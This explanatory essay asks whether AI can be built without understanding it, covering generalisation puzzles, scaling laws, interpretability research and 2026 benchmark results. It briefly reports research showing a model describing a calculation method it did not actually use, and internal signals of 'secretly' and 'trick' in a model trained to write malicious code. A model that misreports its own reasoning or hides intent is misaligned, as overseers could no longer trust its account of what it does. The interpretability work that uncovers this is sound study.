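The quarrel is partly over a word, since both sides accept that people learn a remarkable range of skills and that finite systems must specialise. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both men doubted large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, so the quarrel is not between supporters and sceptics of such models.

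The disagreement still affects what a theory would have to explain. For Hassabis, a theory would have to explain how a brain shaped by hunting and gathering could invent chess and design airliners. Goldfeder and colleagues would put more weight on how quickly a system adapts to tasks that matter, and on the assumptions about the world that make fast learning possible. AIXI makes almost no such assumptions, so even a computable version might leave out much of what they want explained.

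## Do the people who build AI systems know why they work?

The engineers who build large language models don't work from AIXI or any other general theory of intelligence, but they know exactly what goes into their systems. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has no hidden steps. The rule for adjusting the weights, in its basic form, is

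new weight = old weight − η × slope

where the slope is how steeply the error rises as that weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the slope is 4 and η is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.46. Engineers can record every weight and every unit's activity at every step.

The people who build AI systems usually can't say what procedure a trained network follows. They also can't fully explain why it gives good answers in cases that weren't in its training data, or predict which abilities a larger network will have. Simon and colleagues attribute this to complexity, because billions of weights affect one another as they change and nobody has a good description of the data.

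### The network that memorised nonsense

Researchers use the word generalisation for success on new cases. Its best-known puzzle comes from an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues posted in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Zador's group also used, and gave every training picture a label chosen at random. A truck might be a "frog" and the next truck a "cat". They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the result without changing any settings. One network, with about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 training pictures, gave these results:

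| Training labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with two standard safeguards against memorising | 100 percent | 89 percent |
| Real, without the safeguards | 100 percent | 86 percent |
| Random | 100 percent | 10 percent |

With ten categories, guessing would score 10 percent. The network had memorised 50,000 meaningless labels in only modestly more time than it took to learn the real ones. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the pictures with random dots, and the networks memorised those too. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, a network learned 95 percent of more than a million random labels.

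Accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. The networks evidently learned whatever patterns remained and memorised the exceptions.

### Why this upset textbook theory

Textbook theory explains generalisation by limiting choice. A bad classifier can look good on the training examples by luck. This is unlikely for any one classifier, but if training can choose among enough of them, some will probably be lucky. In the simplest version of the theory, training picks one of M possible classifiers using n examples, and new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Then, with at least 95 percent probability,

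error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln M + ln 20) / 2n]

With 1,000 possible classifiers and 50,000 examples, the last term is about 0.01, so a classifier that makes no mistakes in training should be wrong on at most 1 percent of new cases. If each weight in Zhang's network takes 32 bits, the weights can be set in 2 to the power 53 million ways. The formula's upper limit on the network's error rate is then 1,900 percent, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 percent.

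Even if we count only the different classifiers that training can reach, rather than all of those settings, the formula gives 107 percent. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 pictures with ten categories, and a network that fits labels drawn at random can presumably fit nearly all of them. Training must therefore be able to reach about that many classifiers.

The network did almost as well without regularisation, which includes techniques such as a penalty on large weights, and several networks memorised random labels even with some of these techniques switched on. These results count against another reply, which was that regularisation keeps the network simple.

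*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) stresses that the experiment refuted no theorem. The theory specifies when good performance on new cases is guaranteed, and a network can do well without that guarantee. But the theory's explanation of why learning works did fail, at least for these networks.

### How much of the puzzle remains?

Part of the answer is that training has biases nobody deliberately built into it. Suppose a program predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and y = 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−5, 5) all fit this example perfectly, but when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 they predict 10, 4 and −5. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, because x₂ is twice x₁. Training therefore ends at (1, 2), which is also the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

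Mathematicians have proved this for simple models like the one above, which suggests why very large networks don't fail. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that as a model grows, its error on new cases often falls, rises until the model is just big enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. They called this double descent. A model just big enough to fit the data can do so in very few ways, and the fit is likely to be jagged. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and training may settle on a smooth fit.

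Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argued that such behaviour is neither peculiar to neural networks nor very puzzling. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Wilson thinks it needs only a flexible model, a requirement that the model fit the data, and a preference for simpler models among those that fit. Older theory can accommodate this. Replacing ln M in the formula above with k × ln 2, where k is the number of bits needed to describe the chosen classifier in a code fixed beforehand, lets the same formula distinguish a network that learned from one that memorised. A classifier with a 1,000-bit description that makes no training errors then has a guaranteed error of at most 8 percent. One that has memorised 50,000 random labels needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone, which brings the guarantee back to a useless 107 percent.

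This is a real advance, and researchers have since calculated meaningful guarantees of this kind for actual networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the explanation is still incomplete. The length of a description depends on the code used to write it, just as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the choice of programming language. Counting weights is no better, because the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number and can still fit arbitrarily large sets of points with any labels. And a guarantee based on short descriptions is useful only if some short description fits the data. The new explanation therefore seems to need some assumption that the world is simple, which the classical theory did not need.

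They consider several explanations for why the data is simple. The world may be simple in the relevant way, though they find that hard to believe as a general claim. People may make data simple by how they collect and sort it, or each field may need its own explanation.

The random-label experiment suggests that generalisation depends on the data, because only the labels changed while the network, the pictures and the training method stayed the same. A network can also learn something useful from the pictures alone. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can help a network learn real labels for other pictures afterwards, though under some conditions it hurts. Wilson is probably right that generalisation no longer looks like a contradiction, but nobody has explained which features of photographs and language make the fit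 a network tends to find so often the right one.

### A formula for a network's error

Builders can forecast a language model's error surprisingly well. The usual measure, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted the formula

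L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of word pieces it was trained on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for finite data. A and B set the sizes of these penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

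Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion word pieces. For it, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
  ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (using unrounded terms)

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the right word piece a probability of about one in seven. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many weights but trained on only 300 billion word pieces, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it. The formula correctly predicted that the smaller model would be better for roughly the same amount of computing.

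Because the exponents are small, halving the size penalty takes a network nearly eight times larger, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text.

Nobody knows why the formula has this shape. Simon and colleagues mention explanations based on the structure of the data, the way networks store features, and the training method, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic cases before someone measures them. The constants are also uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data taken from the DeepMind paper's graphs, E rose to 1.82. Their version predicts almost the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.97, but with less than half the data penalty, so a formula can predict the total loss accurately without correctly dividing it into causes.

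### Why error does not predict abilities

The formula contains nothing about arithmetic, law or programming. On a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60 percent of the questions correctly and Chinchilla nearly 68 percent. No one could have calculated the size of that improvement from the predicted drop in loss from 1.99 to 1.94.

One reason is that small gains in accuracy on each step can suddenly add up to a large gain on the whole task. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each one right 80 percent of the time will complete the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden new abilities come from scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.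 They have a good case, but a forecaster would still need to know which steps a task involves and how accuracy on each depends on the loss.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows the reach and limits of such forecasts. The company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems, excluding the hardest. But on a test of whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did extremely well.

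### A network that people understand

Researchers have almost completely worked out how some very small networks operate. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. Much later in training, it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

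The network had learned to treat numbers as angles, like positions on a dial with 113 equally spaced marks, each 3.186 degrees from the next. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Adding the angles gives 477.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. A full circle is 113 marks, so going past it subtracts 113.

The network represents an angle x by its cosine and sine, and it combines two angles by the rule taught in school trigonometry:

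cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In the example, this is 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35, or about −0.47, which is the cosine of 117.9 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the angle for c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two angles coincide.

With one dial, 36 and 38 would each score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 37, which would score 1. The network avoids this by using five dials, each with a different step size, so that adding one moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks around the dial. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5, while 36 and 38 would each score about −2.

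Nanda's team found these waves in the network's weights as well as in its activity. Removing any of the five frequencies made performance worse, while removing the others did little or no harm. This result is far better than what Jonas and Kording obtained from their microprocessor, because it gives the network's procedure and shows how its parts carry it out. A programmer could write the procedure in a few lines of code for any computer. By the standard of the quartz watch, it is a principle that someone has extracted and could reuse.

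The network had only about 227,000 weights. Kimi K2, an open language model released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than four million times as many. Another difference is that Nanda's team knew exactly what the smaller network was supposed to compute, and addition has a short mathematical definition. Even so, their solution doesn't apply to every network that does modular addition. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design could learn it by another method.

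### Looking inside language models

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". Interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal computation. Amodei wrote that outsiders are right to be alarmed that AI companies do not understand how their own creations work, and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He hoped that by 2027 researchers would be able to detect most problems in a model by examining its internals, but feared that powerful AI might arrive first.

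One difficulty is that a single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units, with each pattern standing for one thing. They often train a second network to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Amodei said the company had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might have a billion or more.

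A month before the essay, Anthropic's researchers had traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, which did not match what the researchers had traced. The researchers said that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt took hours of human work.

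Other results in 2025 were discouraging. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the feature-finding method to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got features that scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. A feature with a plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the corresponding idea. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using features to detect harmful requests, found that a much simpler method worked better, and gave this line of work a lower priority. Simon and colleagues describe a split between an ambitious camp that wants full explanations and a pragmatic one that mostly wants tools for particular problems.

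### Anthropic's global workspace

The most ambitious recent claim comes from Anthropic, which builds the Claude models. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these models contain something like the workspace that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain. On that theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of those systems can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the brain's control of posture and breathing, which people don't notice, with a plan they can describe and think about.

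To look for a workspace, the researchers invented a tool called the Jacobian lens. As a language model processes text, it carries forward a long list of numbers, h, which each layer changes. The researchers measured how a small change to h at a given layer affects the list at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table, J. The lens then calculates

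scores = W × norm(J × h)

where "norm" adjusts the overall size of the numbers and W turns them into a score for every word piece the model knows. The highest scores show which words the model is inclined to say, now or later, if the occasion arises.

When prompted to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also showed that the model had detected a bug in computer code it was reading. When the researchers suppressed the patterns the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

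The suppression experiment goes beyond correlation, so it is good evidence that these patterns affect what the model does. Still, Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it can show only ideas named by a single word piece, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. They also don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture, since it lacks the feedback loops that the theory emphasises. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

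Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts the company invited, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged questions with one of the researchers while the work was in progress, and that the report changed partly in response. This scrutiny is useful, but it is not independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* does reproduce a small example on an open model, and concludes that the result shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them.

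Even if the workspace result holds up, the lens mainly shows which ideas are available to the model at a given moment. This is like reading the values in a microprocessor's registers, which would have helped Jonas and Kording a great deal. But an engineer would also want to know how the chip gets from one set of values to the next, and nobody can yet describe the equivalent steps for most of what a language model does.

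### Will there be a theory of deep learning?

Simon and thirteen colleagues from universities and research institutes think a theory is taking shape. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. It would predict overall quantities such as a network's error, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

One example concerns the learning rate, η, which scales the size of each training step. Suppose the error near its lowest point is (s/2)x², where x is the distance of a weight from its best value and s is the sharpness of the curve. The slope is sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, and the weight overshoots but gets closer each time. If s is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and every step takes the weight further away. The boundary between these two cases is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021 Jeremy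 Cohen and colleagues found that in real networks, when each step uses all the training data, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists have since explained in detail why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises at all in realistic networks.

In another example, theory has already saved engineers work. The best learning rate normally changes as networks get wider, and searching for it on a huge network is very expensive. By studying what happens as width approaches infinity, theorists found a way to set up networks so that the best rate stays nearly the same. Engineers can now find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

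Simon and colleagues are also encouraged by similarities between networks. Image generators with quite different designs can produce almost identical pictures from the same random starting noise. If the design matters so little, a fairly simple explanation may cover many systems.

They describe present understanding as "primitive" and call interpretability largely a qualitative science. They list ten open questions that they expect a theory to be able to answer within about a decade, including what a feature is in mathematical terms and why some training methods work better than others. They answer the objection that decades of theory have produced little by arguing that large networks are recent and unusually easy to experiment on, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Buchanan and colleagues' compression theory is another attempt to replace trial and error with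 principles.

On the doubtful reading, trained networks are not the kind of thing that can be usefully explained. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, blames the method itself. A typical network has far more weights than it needs, finely adjusted and densely connected. It has few distinct parts that an engineer could remove, change or combine with a conventional program. Erden thinks this makes current AI "incomprehensible and non-engineerable", and wants methods that build in a hierarchy of understandable parts.

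That is close to true of the largest models, but it goes too far as a claim about neural networks in general. Nanda's team worked out the modular-addition network, and Anthropic's researchers can change a model's behaviour by altering chosen patterns inside it. Erden's test is still a good one. Nobody can take whatever lets a language model summarise a contract and rebuild it as a separate program, as a programmer could with the dials.

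Learning mechanics would not provide that program either. Simon and colleagues say it would be too low-level to explain what a network's computations mean, and they look to interpretability for that. Engineers with a mature theory might be able to predict the next model's error to three decimal places and choose its learning rate without a trial run, and still not know how the model proves a theorem.

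## Can intelligence be built without being understood?

The main objection to the sceptical argument is to step 2, the premise that people must know the principles of intelligence before they can build it. Engineers have built language models that prove theorems without being able to say how the models do it. Critics of the premise also point to evolution, to machines that worked before anyone could explain them, and to the history of AI itself. Some also argue that an engineer needs to know only what a brain circuit is for, which is much less than knowing how it works.

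### Evolution as a builder

Human intelligence arose through natural selection, a process that involves no understanding. Genes varied at random, and the variants that helped animals leave more offspring spread. If such a process can produce an intelligent creature, understanding cannot be strictly necessary.

That shows intelligence can be built without being understood, but not that it can be built quickly. Zador's countless quadrillions of animals are more trials than any laboratory will run. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that our own existence is also poor evidence that the task is easy. Even if evolution produced intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion, everybody who wondered about it would live on a planet where it had succeeded. Crows and octopuses are better evidence. Their ancestors split from ours more than 300 million and 500 million years ago, respectively,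 before any of them had large brains, and both became good at solving problems. Evolution seems able to reach that level by several routes, though it has produced language and science only once.

Engineers also search more efficiently than evolution does. Natural selection acts on roughly one piece of information per animal, the number of offspring it left. A training program computes a correction for every weight at once, whereas adjusting a million weights by trial would take a million tests, one for each weight. Some critics claim to have proved that no method can learn human-like intelligence from data in a feasible time. If the proof is correct, it defeats this reply no matter how fast computers become.

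### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, evolved a working circuit in the 1990s without designing it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a chip that software can rewire. In one corner of the chip, a total of 1,800 bits set the functions of 100 cells and their connections to their neighbours, giving 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible circuits. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, which would have made the task easy, and its cells reacted in a few billionths of a second, vastly faster than the tones, and many people thought the task could not be done this way.

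Thompson's program began with 50 random settings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the setting by how much the chip's average output differed between the two tones. The best setting passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 by mixing earlier settings, favouring those with high scores, and then changing an average of 2.7 bits in each.

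The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations required about 250,000 tests and took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of them had no path of wires through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. The input was a square wave, which switches between a high and a low voltage, and later probing showed that the circuit was completely inactive while the input was high. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the input falling, the circuit responded correctly to how long the high part had lasted. The investigators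 guessed that some unknown part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing charge, but could not confirm it.

Thompson did have to understand how to score the circuits. His earlier attempts failed because he checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so a slightly better circuit scored no higher. The finished circuit was closely fitted to the conditions in which it evolved. It worked perfectly within the ten-degree temperature range it had been exposed to, but made mistakes outside it. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, and he needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

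Telling two tones apart is far from intelligence, and a method that finds a good arrangement of 100 cells might fail with billions. But the experiment shows that a working device doesn't need a designer who knows how it works.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped develop the learning rule behind the dopamine theory, draws a related conclusion from the history of AI. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, and that general methods using far more computing have then overtaken those programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture what good players know. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a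 speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat others that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, a researcher can buy 32 times as much computing for the same money after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Waiting less than seven years would then give the same gain as a shortcut that makes a program ten times more efficient. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build in only general methods for discovering things, mainly search and learning.

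If Sutton is right, Kurzweil's plan to give engineers principles learned from the brain could even hold AI back in the long run. But the essay supports its thesis with a short list of successes that Sutton chose, and it doesn't discuss problems where large amounts of computing achieved nothing. People also had to discover the general methods. Convolution, which Sutton says modern vision networks still use, is based on a principle about the visual world. It applies the same small detector everywhere in a picture, so a cat sets off the same response in any corner.

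Large language models support Sutton's lesson less clearly than their builders sometimes suggest. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. According to R&D World, he has since praised Gary Marcus for arguing that such models have serious limitations.

### Knowing what a circuit is for

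Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agrees with the biologists that the brain's details are very hard to work out. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he expects brains to do some useful things in ways that nobody will untangle in the foreseeable future, because evolution can exploit any side effect of a neuron, even the way a dendrite acts as a spring when pulled. But he argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and write their own program to do it. For example, physiologists still can't fully explain the rhythms of the crab's stomach, but a programmer can write a rhythm in a single line of code.

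Thompson's circuit fits both halves of this argument. The people who investigated it could not work out its mechanism, yet a beginner could replace it with a program that counts how often the input rises in a hundredth of a second. A count of ten means the low tone, and a count of a hundred means the high one.

Byrnes also argues that the main principles of human intelligence may be far easier to find than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system. Any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident, or might help in a situation that arises once in five generations, and it would be hard to tell which. Human intelligence is a more definite target because people can list the abilities they want, such as holding a conversation or inventing a machine. He is most confident about the cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system, and much less confident about the older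 regions that control instincts. An instinct might have no simple explanation, because it could help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499.

This is a good answer to Myers, who thought the endless detail of cells and proteins put the project out of reach. It is weaker on how anyone will find out what the cortex is for. A physiologist can see the crab's rhythm on a recording before explaining it. "Predict what happens next and choose actions that bring reward" describes the cortex's job only in outline and leaves out how a child learns so much from so little. Byrnes calls his optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He also doesn't quite reject step 2, since he thinks engineers need to understand what the cortex does. He mainly disputes step 1, because he thinks people already vaguely understand this and could complete that understanding within a few decades.

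### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, AI researchers argued at their main conference about building systems before understanding them. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, were receiving an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, a collection of tricks that worked without anyone knowing why.

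Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, wrote soon afterwards that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, since alchemists do get practical results. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a step they admired but did not understand, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. In other cases, changing the order in which the computer added some numbers had led training to a very different result. They also withdrew one example, because a colleague had traced the failure to an ordinary software bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and caused divisions by zero.

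One criticism of how neural networks are built is that engineers adjust a network's design until the usual training method works on it. A method that reduces the error on the training examples faster can then make the network perform worse on new examples, so engineers cannot improve one part and trust the rest to keep working.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He said inventions had nearly always come before the theory that explained them, and that criticising machine learning for this was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines. In his own career, he had seen most researchers drop neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees, although the networks often worked well. He compared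 this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

The two sides were closer than the insults suggest. Rahimi and Recht asked for better experiments more than for theorems, and said they did not want the field to slow down. In a magazine report excerpted by Bownds (2018), Rahimi recommended removing parts of a program one at a time to see what each contributes. The same report quotes Chollet as saying that people relied on "folklore and magic spells" to choose settings such as the learning rate. Nobody in the dispute defended step 2. The field has kept building, as LeCun rightly said it could, but Rahimi was right that it did not understand what it built. Simon and colleagues still called its understanding "primitive" nine years later.

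Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the cryptography of earlier centuries, which had no mathematical theory, to alchemy. This comparison is less favorable to LeCun. Many people thought the Vigenère cipher was unbreakable until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method of breaking it in 1863. A steam engine that doesn't work stops pumping, but the cipher's users could not have learned of its weakness from experience, because a message still arrives when an enemy has read it.

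### What did the early engineers know?

LeCun's examples are one-line assertions, and some are better than others. The telescope did come before a good theory of lenses. The computer is a poor example, because in 1936, about a decade before the first general-purpose electronic computers, Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation. Radio came before information theory, as LeCun says, but it followed from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves. It is hard to imagine anyone building the nuclear reactor of 1942 without knowing the physics of fission.

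The steam engine is his best example. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder and a spray of cold water condensed it, so that the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Newcomen had no theory of heat, though scientists of the previous century had measured the pressure of the atmosphere. In the 1760s Watt measured how much steam a model Newcomen engine wasted in reheating its cylinder after every spray, then added a separate condenser so the cylinder could stay hot. Carnot published his theory of heat engines only in 1824, and hardly anyone read it at first. The mines of Cornwall had begun in 1811 to publish monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Engineers copied whatever worked, and the average amount raised per bushel roughly tripled in about thirty years.

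The history of flight gives mixed evidence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, points out that the Wright brothers studied birds closely. It argues that engineers could abandon flapping wings only because they already had a science of aerodynamics that applied to both birds and planes, and that AI has no such shared science. The Wrights did study birds, but engineers abandoned flapping wings before they had that science. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799. The Wrights flew in 1903, and theorists did not properly work out how a wing produces lift until the first two decades of the twentieth century.

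What the Wrights had was a formula with numbers to be filled in by experiment:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

Here k is a constant for the pressure of moving air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of k was 0.005, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. When the Wrights' 1901 glider lifted much less than it should have, they worked out a value of about 0.0033, then built a wind tunnel and measured C for some 200 small wings. The difference between the two values of k was enough to keep an aircraft on the ground. Their 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. To lift that weight at 30 miles an hour, with C at 0.5, it would need about 330 square feet of wing using the old constant and about 505 using the corrected one, just under the 510 it had.

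Lack of theory, or contempt for it, did cause some expensive failures. In 1853 John Ericsson tested a ship driven by hot air, believing that its engine could use the same heat over and over. The new science of thermodynamics ruled this out. The engines were enormous and feeble, and steam engines soon replaced them. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858 after about three weeks. William Thomson had calculated that the delay in a cable grows with the square of its length, so a cable ten times as long delays signals a hundred times as much, and he recommended weak currents and a sensitive detector. The company's electrician rejected the theory and applied about 2,000 volts, which probably destroyed a cable that was already faulty.

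History therefore counts heavily against step 2, though it doesn't support LeCun's "almost always". Inventors without a theory did well when they could measure success, fail without serious harm and try again, but badly when one failure was ruinous or when small-scale experience misled them about a larger scale. Training a neural network fits the first description very well, because its builders can measure the error at every step. Predicting whether the trained network will behave well in untested situations is more like the problem of the telegraph cable.

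### The record

In 2026 the engineers' results improved much faster than anyone's understanding did. Two difficult tests give the clearest picture.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple grid games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Chollet (2026) introduced it in March and reported that people can solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its publisher, Epoch AI, has since corrected it.

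| Test | Best early AI score | Best score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | About 0.5 percent (March 2026) | 62.7 percent |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 percent (July 2025, original set) | 97.6 percent (corrected set) |

Both September scores belong to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* is among the reports of the mathematics score. Correcting the problem set can't account for much of the rise. Even if half the original problems had been impossible to answer, a system that solved 5 percent of the whole set would have solved only 10 percent of the answerable half.

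A system's performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on what it is allowed to remember. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long records of play. In that setup, at its highest effort level, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after learning to win.

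Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that such scores depend on heavily optimised instructions to the model, and that rival companies can't use the setup behind the 99.9 percent. The complaint about access is a good reason to compare companies by the lower figure. The complaint about instructions is less persuasive for this test, because the lower figure comes from a minimal setup and is still more than a hundred times the March score.

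Nobody discovered the principles of intelligence between March and September, yet Astra's makers produced a much better system, without being able to say in advance how it would behave. ARC Prize's figures show an odd pattern that no theory of these systems predicted. In the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2 percent with extended reasoning off, only 17.5 percent with a little of it, and 62.7 percent with the most.

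### What becomes of the complexity brake?

Allen and Greaves thought that their third route, building intelligent software from scratch, required a deep understanding of cognition. The scores are strong evidence that they were wrong, at least for a large part of what people use intelligence to do. They were thinking of software that people write, and slow progress in understanding cognition need not slow the training of networks, any more than ignorance of thermodynamics slowed the Cornish engineers. They could still be right that there will be no singularity by 2045, since ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is even AGI.

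AI systems have also begun to do some of the work of AI research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that new models had gone from being able to do about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent, according to R&D World. He described an engineer who gave a model a design document and watched it write the program, add measurements and keep improving the result. Brockman's figures are rough, and they describe his own company's product. Even if they are accurate, a machine that did 80 percent of the work instantly would make the whole job only five times faster, because the remaining 20 percent would take as long as before.

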